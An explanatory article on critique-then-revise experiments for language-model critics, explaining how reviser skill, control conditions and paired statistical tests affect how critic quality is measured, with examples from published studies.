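# Separating critic quality from reviser skill in critique-then-revise experiments

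## What a critique-then-revise experiment measures

A critique-then-revise experiment evaluates the criticism that language models write. One model answers a question, a second model (the critic) comments on the answer, and a third (the reviser) rewrites the answer after reading the comment. The experimenter scores the rewritten answer and treats the improvement as a sign of the comment's quality. Researchers use the method to rank models as critics and, increasingly, to train them. Its main difficulty is that the improvement depends on the reviser as well as the critic. The reviser can fail to use a correct comment, or improve the answer for reasons unrelated to the comment.

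### The three roles

The generator writes the initial answer, and the critic comments on it. The reviser receives the question, the initial answer and the critique, and writes a new answer. Papers also call the reviser a refiner, an actor, a solver or an executor.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. In one example, the narrator of the source passage describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The task is to summarise the story's setting. The initial answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique, one sentence long, is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revised answer places the story in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft and is otherwise almost unchanged.

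Even in this example, the critic and the reviser both contributed to the correction. The critique didn't mention Minecraft, so the reviser had to find it in the passage. If the critique had included the whole corrected sentence, which is called answer leakage, even an unskilled reviser could have made the revision by copying it.

The same model can answer, critique and revise. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on every task, so it criticised and revised its own work. *RL4F* (2023) used a small trained critic to write the comments and an unchanged GPT-3 to answer and revise. In the *RealCritic* benchmark (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a critique and a corrected solution in the same response, and the critique counts as good if the corrected solution is right. A model that ignored its own critique and solved the problem afresh would do well on such a test. Tang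 and colleagues tuned the prompt and added a later check to discourage this shortcut. But even when a model uses its critique, its score combines skill at critiquing with skill at revising.

The basic quantity is the revision gain, the score of the revised answer minus the score of the initial answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case from a creative-writing benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model's initial answers averaged 72.33, and its revisions using critiques from a specially trained critic averaged 75.11, a revision gain of 2.78. The same model averaged 73.30 when it revised without a critique, so about a third of the gain came from making a second attempt. The net critique gain is the score after revision with the critique minus the same reviser's score after revision without one, which here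 is 1.81.

### Why researchers score the revision

Critiques entered this literature as a way to help people judge model output. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their output, and those judgements become unreliable when the output is hard to check. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. A model that points out flaws might let people judge work they could not judge unaided. Saunders and colleagues found some support for this idea. Labelers who could see model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. They caught deliberately planted flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

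Measuring a critic this way is expensive, and so is rating its critiques directly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. To evaluate it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe each one. Contractors then compared four critiques at a time, rating on seven-point scales whether each caught the bug, what it missed, and whether it invented problems. The critiques that contractors wrote themselves for comparison took a median of around fifty minutes per example. Critiques are also not obviously easier to judge than the answers they discuss. In the summarisation study, agreement on comparisons between critiques was around 75%, no higher than for comparisons between answers.

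An easier method is to ask the critic whether a solution is correct and compare its verdict with an answer key. This can pass bad critiques, because a critic can guess that a solution is wrong without being able to say where. Tang and colleagues checked the method against human ratings of critiques from an earlier benchmark, CriticBench. The raters judged 30.1% of the critiques to be low in quality, but most of these (26.0% of the whole sample) had the right verdict, so the method would have passed them.

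Scoring the revision avoids both problems, at least where answers are checkable. A wrong solution to a math problem may have many good critiques, but the problem usually has one answer. For code, *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs the revised program in a sandbox. Scoring the revision also tests whether anyone can act on a critique. Direct metrics do not fully capture this, so *EnGRICH* (2026) compares critiques directly with human ones and also runs a revision test on two frozen models. Saunders and colleagues had already used revision as "another check" on their critics in 2022. In creative writing the advantage is smaller, since a judge model has to score the revised answer and the experimenter has to trust the judge.

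The reviser is therefore an imperfect stand-in for the person the critique was meant to help. That person has to decide whether the work is good, while the reviser has to repair it, which can be much harder. A reader may understand at once that a proof divides by zero but have no idea how to fix it. The form of help also affects people in ways that it may not affect a reviser. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave human raters ten versions of the same underlying AI fact-checking assistant. Showing the assistant's explanation, confidence and labels led people to rely on it too much, while showing only search results and evidence produced more appropriate trust. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping.

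Better revisions are not enough to show that a critic is useful for oversight. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that adding even its simplest trained critic raised accuracy on a set of competition math problems by 7.34 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.10 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, and takes this as a sign that critique models are an effective method of scalable oversight. The gains show that the critiques helped those two models solve problems. Testing whether the critiques would also help a person notice an error in a solution requires an experiment with human participants.

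### A simple model of the fix rate

A little arithmetic shows how the reviser enters the result. The model below is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that every initial answer contains one flaw, and define three probabilities:

- *d* is the chance that the critique correctly identifies the flaw.
- *e* is the chance that the reviser fixes the flaw, given a correct critique.
- *u* is the unaided fix rate, the chance that the reviser fixes the flaw when it gets no useful critique.

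Suppose also that a critique which misses the flaw does no harm, so the reviser falls back on *u*. The share of flawed answers that end up fixed is then

fix rate = *d·e* + (1 − *d*)·*u*

Without any critique the fix rate would be *u*. Subtracting it leaves the net critique gain:

net critique gain = *d·e* + (1 − *d*)·*u* − *u* = *d*(*e* − *u*)

For two critics A and B that work with the same reviser, the difference in fix rate is

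difference = (*d*A − *d*B)(*e* − *u*)

The first bracket describes the critics. The second describes the reviser and multiplies any difference between the critics. Suppose critic A finds the flaw 80% of the time, critic B finds it 50% of the time, and three revisers receive their critiques.

| Reviser | *e* | *u* | Fix rate with critic A (*d* = 0.8) | Fix rate with critic B (*d* = 0.5) | Difference |
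|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.15 | 0.05 | 13% | 10% | 3 points |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.20 | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.85 | 93% | 90% | 3 points |

Although the critics are the same throughout, critic A looks far better with the middling reviser, and the two look almost alike with the weak or the strong one. The weak reviser cannot use a good critique, and the strong one hardly needs it because it finds and fixes most flaws by itself. The strong reviser's case is a reviser ceiling, where performance is so high with or without good critiques that we can no longer tell critics apart. A reader who sees only the three-point difference cannot know whether the reviser was too weak, the reviser was too strong, or the critics were about equally good.

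In the model, the ratio of the two critics' net critique gains recovers their relative quality with any reviser. The gains are 8 and 5 points with the weak reviser, 48 and 30 with the middling one, and 8 and 5 again with the strong one, so the ratio is always 1.6, which is 0.8 divided by 0.5. In practice, noise would make a ratio of gains as small as 8 and 5 points nearly worthless. With 300 flawed answers per critic, treated as independent samples, the weak reviser's three-point difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

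Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. Suppose one group tests critic A with the weak reviser and another tests critic B with the middling one. The published net gains will be 8 points and 30 points, so critic B, the worse critic, will seem nearly four times as helpful. The usual remedy is a fixed-reviser protocol, in which every critic's comments go to the same reviser, with the same initial answers and settings. This makes (*e* − *u*) the same for both critics, but it can still be small.

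Real revisers differ this much in at least some of these quantities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide figures for *u* in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. They asked each model every question a second time, without feedback, and counted the repairs. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Llama3-70B-Instruct repaired 48.1% of its wrong answers and DeepSeek-67B-Chat repaired 3.7%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the mistakes, since each model was repairing its own. These are models of 2024, but they show how much two systems of similar size can differ.

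The cleanest way to isolate *e* is to set *d* to 1 with oracle feedback, which is correct because it comes from a checker, an answer key or the grading rubric. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) did this with writing constraints such as an exact word count. Final success still varied widely between models and did not follow a simple ordering by size. Experimenters therefore have to measure *e* for each reviser, since parameter count is a poor guide to it.

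*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) comes close to measuring the bracket (*e* − *u*). Its models translate plain-language requirements into a formal logic for signals that change over time. In one condition the model received specific feedback on its mistake, and in the other it was told only that its translation was wrong and that it should try again. Accuracy was higher with specific feedback for all four models, by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points. The two largest differences were for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which fits the idea that a small model can gain more from being told where the error is. Small models in general should not be expected to show this benefit, since the weak reviser in the table gains little from anything.

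Kim and colleagues varied one role at a time on a thousand writing tasks. In five comparisons, they swapped a smaller critic for a larger one and kept the reviser and the initial answers. The revision gain rose by between 0.02 and 0.15 on a ten-point scale, although a judge model rated the larger critic's comments as better every time. In four comparisons, they kept the critique and swapped in a larger reviser, and the gain rose by between 0.31 and 0.56. These results don't establish that the reviser matters several times as much as the critic, because the four reviser comparisons have no condition without a critique, and some of the larger revisers' advantage may be a higher *u*. *e* seems to have risen as well, since the larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely, by 1.0 to 1.8 points on a second judge score.

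### What the model leaves out

The single number *e* combines at least two steps. The reviser must first act on the critique, which is uptake, and must then get the correction right. A reviser that replaces one wrong answer with another has made a miscorrection, though it may have followed the critique faithfully. A reviser can also fail to act on a good critique. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compares ways of organising several models to solve hard math problems. The arrangement with the more precise reviewer changed its next answer far less often after a useful critique, so it repaired fewer errors.

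More seriously, the model omits misleading critiques. It assumes that a critic who misses the flaw leaves the reviser no worse off, which is often false. McAleese and colleagues found that their critics sometimes reported nonexistent bugs, and warned that these reports could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Critiques can mislead revising models too. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) gave several models critiques from two critics. Critiques from the paper's own critic improved all of the models, while those from RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B often lowered their scores. A possible cause, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that training a model on critiques paired with revisions may teach it to follow critiques indiscriminately, including incorrect ones.

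The formula can account for this if we replace *u* in its second term with a lower number, the fix rate after a misleading critique. Suppose a wrong critique lowers the fix rate of the strong reviser in the table from 85% to 60%. The overall fix rate is then 88% with critic A and 77.5% with critic B. The gap between the critics grows from 3 points to 10.5, and critic B is worse than no critic, since the reviser alone would have fixed 85%. The gap reflects a real difference between the critics, but its size depends on how readily the reviser follows critiques.

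The model also starts from answers that are all flawed. In use, many initial answers are correct, and a revision can ruin them. Yang and colleagues write the full accounting as

accuracy after = (accuracy before × share of correct answers kept) + (error rate before × share of wrong answers repaired)

Their figures for GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K show how the two terms trade off. The model started at 93.6% accuracy, kept 96.8% of its correct answers and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones. Because it had far more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to repair, it lost about 3 points and gained about 1.5, and accuracy fell to 92.1%. Telling a model to look for errors can make the result worse. With such a prompt, Llama3-8B-Instruct repaired slightly more of its wrong answers on the same problems (47.9% against 44.9%) but kept far fewer of its correct ones (77.7% against 91.7%). The formula then gives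 a final accuracy of about 69%, below the initial 71.0%. These tests used no outside critic, so they show how easily revision can spoil correct answers, but not how any particular critic would affect them.

Tang and colleagues saw the same damage with critiques of other models' solutions. Half of the solutions in their benchmark were initially correct. After GPT-4o criticised and corrected the solutions, 84.6% were correct on GSM8K, but only 30.5% were correct on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An experiment that used only flawed answers would not have shown this damage, and would have made a critic that objects to everything look better than it is.

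A revision can also damage an answer that was already flawed. *Seq@K* (2026) tracked revisions against lists of criteria and found that many addressed all of the feedback but still failed, because they broke a criterion the previous version had met. The model can't represent this because it allows only one flaw per answer.

The model's last omission is that it treats *e* as a property of the reviser that stays the same whichever critic wrote the comment. Kim and colleagues describe a case where this fails, in which the task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. An 8-billion-parameter critic asked for local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger part. A 32-billion-parameter critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated the larger critic's comments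 higher, at 9.00 against 8.33. But the same 8-billion-parameter reviser carried out most of the smaller critic's requests and only scattered pieces of the larger critic's, with adherence scores of 8.75 and 3.50. The case shows that a critique that suits one reviser can be too demanding for another, but Kim and colleagues picked it to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

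To look for such effects, an experimenter needs a cross-matrix, a table of results in which every critic is paired with every reviser. The interaction is the part of the results that depends on the pairing and can't be reproduced by adding a critic effect to a reviser effect. The invented table above is a small cross-matrix with an interaction, because critic A's lead is 3 points in two rows and 18 in the other. This interaction comes entirely from (*e* − *u*), which can change the size of the lead but can't reverse it as long as a correct critique helps every reviser at least a little. If the ranking of critics reverses from one reviser to another, as it does in some experiments, and chance doesn't explain the reversal, one of the model's assumptions has failed.

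## Comparing critics with one fixed reviser

To compare critics fairly, the experimenter has to give them all the same reviser and also hold the initial answers, prompts and scoring constant.

### The procedure

The experimenter first freezes the initial answers by generating them once and giving every critic the same set. Otherwise a critic can look good because it started from worse answers. In one mode of the RealCritic benchmark, for example, each model criticises and corrects its own solutions. Tang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini was the only one of six models to improve on average in this mode. Its largest gain came on a set of college math problems, where its score rose from 20.1% to 44.1%. The other five models had initially scored between 40.1% and 46.2%, so o1-mini only reached about where they had started. Its gain may be due more to its poor first attempts than to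 its skill as a critic.

The frozen set of answers should include correct answers as well as flawed ones. For RealCritic's shared set of solutions, Tang and colleagues took each wrong solution from the strongest model that had failed the problem, because weak models' mistakes often come with too little reasoning to criticise.

Next, every critic comments on every answer, with the same prompt and information. If one critic could see the answer key or run the code and another could not, the experiment would partly measure that advantage. To limit answer leakage, the prompt should also state whether critics may write out a corrected answer. The experimenter keeps empty or garbled comments and passes them to the reviser like the rest. If critics fail mostly on hard items, dropping those items would inflate the score of whichever critic fails most.

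One reviser then receives the question, the initial answer and a single critique, without the critic's name. It starts a fresh conversation each time, so one critic's comments cannot influence how it handles another's. The prompt and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next word, stay the same because a change in either could raise or lower the fix rate by itself.

Most decoding settings involve some randomness, so the same critique can lead to a successful revision on one attempt and a failed one on the next. Experimenters can reduce this noise by drawing several revisions per critique and averaging the results. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) drew 25 in one experiment in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* Having the reviser always choose the most probable next word also removes most of the randomness, but the experimenter then judges each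 critique by a single revision, which might have been different if the critique had been worded slightly differently.

The scorer sees the revised answer but not the critique, because a judge who has read the critique may reward the reviser for following it even if the answer did not improve. Scoring with an answer key or a set of tests avoids this problem. A judge model needs another safeguard, because these models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had their judge compare each revised answer with the initial one in both orders when they prepared their training data.

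### Paired testing

The last step is to compare the critics item by item. Each initial answer now has one revision per critic, so the results are paired. The table below shows invented results for two critics on 300 flawed answers.

| | Fixed with critic B | Not fixed with critic B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed with critic A** | 150 | 36 | 186 |
| **Not fixed with critic A** | 18 | 96 | 114 |
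| **Total** | 168 | 132 | 300 |

The reviser fixed 62% of the answers with critic A's comments and 56% with critic B's. If we ignored the pairing and treated these as separate samples of 300, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of 4.0 points, and two equally good critics would differ by at least this much about 13% of the time.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the pairing. It sets aside the 246 answers on which both critics had the same result, because these don't favour either critic. On the remaining 54 answers, one critic's comments led to a fix and the other's did not. If the critics were equally helpful to this reviser, each of the 54 would be like a coin toss, and we would expect about 27 for each critic. The actual split is 36 to 18. The test statistic is

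(36 − 18)² / (36 + 18) = 324 / 54 = 6.0

which corresponds to a probability of about 1.4%. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities, which is safer when the counts are small, gives about 2%. The standard error of the difference falls from 4.0 points to 2.4, and the 95% confidence interval for critic A's lead runs from about 1 point to 11.

Pairing helps because many answers have the same outcome whichever critic comments on them. Some flaws are so easy that the reviser always fixes them, and others are too hard for it to fix. In an unpaired analysis, this variation between answers counts as noise.

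The experimenter should tabulate initially correct answers separately and count how many the reviser kept. Pooling them with the flawed answers could hide the fact that a critic repairs many answers but ruins just as many. If the reviser makes several revisions per critique, the experimenter should compute a success rate for each answer with each critic, then test the average difference between the critics' rates. Treating 25 revisions of one program as 25 separate items would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Comparing many critics also produces false alarms. Ten critics make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of those pairs would look different even if all ten were equally good.

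Randomness in the reviser also produces disagreements like the 54 in the table. This can be checked by sending one critic's comments through the reviser twice and counting how often the outcome changes. If it changes on 50 of 300 answers, most of the disagreement between two critics could come from the reviser's decoding. McNemar's test would still be valid, but detecting a real difference would require more answers.

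### When the critic or the generator revises

Many published critique scores come from other designs, so readers need to know who revised the answers before they can interpret a score.

In RealCritic, the critic also revises, so the score mixes critique skill with revision skill. The initial answers are fixed in the main mode, where every model critiques the same collected solutions. RealCritic does not require a check for models that solve the problem afresh, because human reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled responses criticised the solution before correcting it. But a model can follow that format and still work out its own solution while it writes the critique.

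The scores reflect more than problem-solving, because examining and repairing a given solution is partly a separate skill. Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct had the best average accuracy when the models solved the problems directly (67.6%), but came third at correcting other models' solutions (58.7%). o1-mini came third at solving directly (59.3%) and first at correcting (65.6%).

The benchmark *CRITICEVAL* (2024) scores critiquing and revising separately. For critiquing, GPT-4 grades each model's written comments against reference comments that human annotators have checked and corrected. For revising, the model rewrites a flawed answer. It apparently works from the human-checked comments, because two models' main correction scores are identical to their scores in a separate experiment where they revised from those comments. A high correction score is therefore evidence that a model revises well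 when given good advice, which is close to *e* in the formula from the previous section, but not that its own critiques would help a reviser.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced MetaCritique, which scores a critique without revising the answer. GPT-4 breaks the critique into single claims. The score combines the share of those claims that are true with the share of a reference critique's points that the critique covers. Sun and colleagues used a fixed reviser only to validate the method. For each of 100 flawed answers, GPT-4 wrote one revision from each of two critiques by randomly chosen models. GPT-4 and human judges then compared the two revisions. Revisions based on the critique with the higher MetaCritique score won more often.

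This result supports the scoring method, at least when GPT-4 is the reviser, but a critic's place on the MetaCritique leaderboard still depends only on GPT-4's assessment of its claims. GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques, scored the competing critiques and judged one set of revisions. If it is biased toward a certain kind of comment, that bias could affect every stage. The human judges provide a check only at the last stage, when the revisions are judged.

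Yu and colleagues train critics with Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, in which the model that wrote an answer also revises it. They test critics the same way, using initial answers from five Llama models. The main score reflects how often GPT-4 prefers the revised answer to the initial one. The reviser differs between answers, but each answer has the same reviser whichever critic comments on it, so a reader can still compare critics answer by answer. A critic's overall score measures how much its comments helped the five related models on average.

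Comparisons between the five revisers are harder to interpret. Scores rose with the size and capability of the model that wrote and revised the answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to stronger models being better at interpreting critiques and following instructions. But the stronger models also started from different answers, with different flaws. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give several revisers the same model's answers.

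### An early fixed-reviser study

In 2023, researchers often had language models repair their own code. A model would write a program and run it against tests. If the program failed, the model would explain the error and write a new version. Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor explanations were limiting the repairs. To test this, they had a stronger model write the explanations while a weaker model still wrote and repaired the programs.

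The experiments used Python problems from HumanEval and 300 tasks sampled from the harder APPS. On HumanEval, Code Llama (13 billion parameters) received feedback from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On APPS, Code Llama received feedback from GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 received it from GPT-4. In every pairing, the weaker model solved more problems with the stronger model's feedback than with its own. It also did better than it would have by using the same number of attempts to write new programs from scratch.

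Comparing repair with fresh attempts is a demanding test, and self-repair often did no better than the fresh attempts. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for an APPS problem and repaired each failure once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. With two programs and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts.

The experiment with feedback from another model departed from the protocol by generating the explanation and the repair in separate steps with different prompts. When a model used its own feedback, it wrote both in a single response. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the change in procedure.

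A smaller experiment with human feedback was better controlled. Olausson and colleagues took 40 failing programs written by GPT-4 and recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong, with two people commenting on each program. They also used two of GPT-4's own explanations for each program. GPT-4 then made 25 repairs from every explanation, and a repair counted as successful if it passed the tests.

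| Problem difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4 feedback | Repairs that passed, human feedback | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% | 19.6 points | 1.5 |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% | 26.3 points | 2.4 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% | 11.0 points | 4.0 |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% | 19.3 points | 1.6 |

The programs, the reviser and the tests were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the feedback or from chance. Olausson and colleagues point out that the ratio grows with difficulty, and conclude that GPT-4's feedback falls further behind on harder problems. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the reported percentages imply 28 introductory programs but only six at each of the harder levels. The difference in percentage points is also smallest on the competition problems, perhaps because GPT-4 often couldn't follow even good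 advice on them.

The human feedback may have worked better partly because it was more accurate. Olausson and colleagues read all 160 explanations and judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. They also checked whether the explanations gave away the answer. Only two of the human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so the reviser was rarely copying a finished solution. But people suggested a large change, such as a different algorithm, somewhat more often than GPT-4 did (23 explanations against 18), and on a hard problem, naming the right algorithm can give away a good part of the answer.

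The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4 revised without an explanation, so we can't calculate a net critique gain for either source. The human advantage was found with a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and may not hold for later models. It also doesn't hold on every measure of quality. On the MetaCritique leaderboard, which covers other tasks, human-written critiques scored below GPT-3.5's (64.0 against 68.7). The human critiques contained fewer false claims but covered fewer of the reference points.

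Later work confirms that better feedback can help a weak reviser a lot. In the *CRITICEVAL* experiment, two models revised math and coding answers using comments from three sources. The table shows how many of the revised answers were correct.

| Reviser | Llama-2-70B's comments | InternLM2-20B's comments | Human-checked comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 7.2% | 10.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.3% | 12.5% | 42.3% |

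Both revisers fixed several times as many answers with the human-checked comments as with either model's comments. Part of this gain may come from answer leakage, because GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the human-checked comments, which annotators then revised.

Olausson and colleagues showed that poor feedback limited some models on some coding problems. Other results suggest that something else can be the obstacle in other settings. Larger critics had a small effect in Kim and colleagues' writing experiments, and *Precise but Uncoupled* reported critiques that went unused.

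### One reviser, one ranking

A fixed-reviser experiment ranks critics by how much they help the reviser the experimenter chose. The ranking may hold for other revisers, as it did in the *CRITICEVAL* experiment, where InternLM2's comments led to more correct answers than Llama-2's with both revisers. The lead varied, however, from about 3 points with one reviser to 7 with the other. The test set had only 200 math and coding items, so the smaller lead amounts to roughly six answers.

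Yu and colleagues also found that a critic's lead varied with the model doing the revising. They compared critics trained on the results of revision with critics trained on a judge's preferences between critiques. The critics trained on revision results were only slightly ahead when smaller models revised, but had a clear lead when 70-billion-parameter models did. The initial answers changed along with the revisers, so the revisers may not fully explain the difference.

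Using a single reviser can also hide differences between critics. Yu and colleagues had people judge critiques and revisions of 200 answers, comparing one of their trained critics with three competing critics. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote all the revisions. The trained critic's margins, its share of wins minus its share of losses, were as follows.

| Rival critic | Margin on critiques | Margin on revisions |
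|---|---|---|
| Same model, trained on preferences between critiques | 8.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Same model, without critic training | 31.0 points | 22.5 points |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 50.5 points | 19.5 points |

People valued the three rivals' comments very differently, but the comments were about equally useful to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Perhaps people reward qualities in a critique that don't help with revision. Or perhaps this reviser, a small model from 2023, was too weak to benefit from the better comments, and a stronger one would have revealed differences between the three rivals. An experiment with one reviser can't distinguish these explanations.

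The ranking of two critics could even reverse with a different reviser. Suppose one critic identifies the faulty step in a proof but doesn't say how to fix it, while another finds the fault less reliably but spells out every change when it does. A reviser that can work out the repair by itself would do better with the first critic, and one that needs instructions might do better with the second. Testing only one of these revisers would give results that are accurate for that model but misleading for the other.

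## Subtracting what the reviser gains without a real critique

Giving every critic the same reviser allows a fair ranking, but it doesn't show how much each critic helped, because revisers often improve an answer even with no critique or a useless one. To estimate the critic's contribution, the experimenter also runs the reviser under control conditions, which replace the critique with something less informative, and subtracts the gain in those conditions from the gain with the real critique.

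### Five controls

| Control | What the reviser receives | What subtracting it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | Question, initial answer and a request to improve it | The benefit of a second look |
| Generic critique | Question, initial answer and one fixed comment used for every item | The benefit of general advice |
| Shuffled critique | Question, initial answer and the critic's comment on another item | The benefit of the critic's style, length and habitual advice |
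| Bare failure notice | Question, initial answer and a statement that the answer is wrong | The benefit of knowing that something is wrong |
| Fresh attempt | Question only | The benefit of another try |

The net critique gain is defined relative to revision without a critique, and one run of this control serves for every critic in the experiment. The control can't show whether the reviser changes more just because the prompt contains a comment. The generic critique tests for this. The shuffled critique is a stricter test because it has the length, tone and layout of the critic's real comments. It also includes any advice the critic gives on almost every draft, such as a request for more examples.

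A bare failure notice gives the reviser information. *Feedback Friction* (2025) used one as its simplest kind of feedback: "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again." On a question with four options, a guesser who learns that one option is wrong improves from 25% to 33%. On a true-or-false question, the notice reveals the answer. If every initial answer in an experiment is wrong, any critique that objects to the answer conveys as much as the notice does, so subtracting the notice's gain isolates what the rest of the critique adds. If some initial answers are correct, the experimenter needs the answer key to send the notice only for the wrong ones, so the control benefits from information the critic didn't have.

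The fresh attempt matters most when the experimenter has selected only wrong initial answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a set. If we collect its failures and have it start from scratch, it will solve about 40% of them without repairing anything. If a critic's comments led to the same 40%, they would have contributed no more than another try.

The experimenter also has to match the conditions for compute, and the right match depends on the question. To learn whether the content of a critique matters, the experimenter gives every condition the same number of revisions, with the same length limit. To learn whether critiques are worth the compute they use, the experimenter gives every condition the same total compute, counting the critic's output and the longer prompts that include it. A condition without a critic can then use the compute it saves for more attempts.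 Counting tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is a reasonable way to measure compute when the models are alike, but a token from a large critic usually takes more computation than one from a small reviser. When there are several attempts, a set of tests, a judge model or some other method has to choose among them, and every condition should use the same selection method.

### The controls on WritingBench

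Kim and colleagues ran three of these controls in the creative-writing experiment described earlier. Every condition used Qwen3-8B as the reviser and the same initial answers, which scored 72.33 on average.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Average score after revision | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's comment on another item | 72.88 | 0.55 |
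| Trained critic's comment on the right item | 75.11 | 2.78 |

Revising with the generic critique, which asked for better correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality, was barely better than revising without a critique. The shuffled critiques left the answers 0.42 points worse than no critique did, perhaps because the reviser tried to carry out requests that didn't fit the text. The shuffled condition is therefore a poor baseline here, because subtracting it would credit the critic with 2.23 points, some of which would only reflect the harm done by mismatched critiques. Kim and colleagues instead compared the real critiques with the generic critique, the strongest control, which leaves a gain of 1.77 points.

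The controls also change how the critics compare. The same reviser gained 1.49 points with comments from gpt-oss-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model with no special training as a critic, and 2.78 with comments from an 8-billion-parameter critic trained to help this reviser. Subtracting the gain without a critique leaves 0.52 points for the large critic and, as before, 1.81 for the small one. This reduces the large critic's benefit from more than half of the small one's to less than a third. About two-thirds of the large critic's apparent benefit came from the second look.

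Subtraction takes the same amount from both critics, so it doesn't change their ranking or the 1.29-point gap between them. An experimenter who only wants to know which critic is better for this reviser doesn't need the control. Any claim that a critic helped, or that one critic helped several times as much as another, does require it.

The comparison has no error margins. In another experiment on the same benchmark, Kim and colleagues repeated each run three times and found standard deviations of roughly 0.1 points. If the revision scores are about as noisy, the 0.04-point difference between the generic critique and no critique is too small to distinguish from noise, while the large critic's 0.52 is probably real. The ratio of 1.81 to 0.52 is still rough, since a small error in the 0.52 would change it a lot.

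We would have learned little about these averages from a fresh attempt, because Kim and colleagues revised all the initial answers instead of only the bad ones. New answers from the same model with the same settings should again average about 72.33. The experiment doesn't show whether the compute spent on critiques would have been better used elsewhere, for example to write several revisions without critiques and keep the best.

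### Revising or starting again

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had made that comparison in a 2022 summarisation study. They trained their models to revise an answer given only the question and the answer (direct refinement) or given a critique as well (conditional refinement). Conditional refinement did better only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful (best-of-N selection). Choosing from more critiques seemed to improve the revisions further, though the results were noisy.

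Selection takes extra compute, so Saunders and colleagues added it to the alternatives too. In one, the model wrote eight summaries from scratch and kept the one it rated least open to criticism. This used roughly as much compute as selecting among critiques and did about as well. In the other, the model directly refined the same summary eight times and kept the best version, which seemed to work at least as well as using critiques and possibly better. They concluded that critiques might not be competitive at equal compute. These were early models, and the finding may not hold for later ones. But without selection among the direct refinements, the experiment would have made the critiques look better than they were.

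In the main comparison, the model could keep its original summary if it rated the revision lower. Without this option, small models did exceptionally badly at conditional refinement. A rule for rejecting bad revisions can therefore hide the damage critiques do. The experimenter should apply the same rule to every condition and also report the results without it.

Seeing the old answer can itself make a reviser do worse. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on MBPP+, which has 378 short Python tasks. Each model wrote one program per task. If the program failed the tests, the model had up to eight more tries, and the task counted as solved if any of them passed. The conditions differed in what the model saw before each retry. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

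| Model size | First program only | Fresh attempts | Failed program and bare notice | Failed program and test output | Failed program, test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

With the smallest model, the solve rate rose by 12.2 points with test output, from 56.6% to 68.8%, and by 18.3 points with fresh attempts. Showing the model its failed program and the test output therefore lowered the solve rate by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts. Fresh attempts also did best with the 3-billion-parameter model. With the largest model, the differences between fresh attempts and the other conditions were too small to distinguish from chance. Test output never did significantly better than the bare notice.

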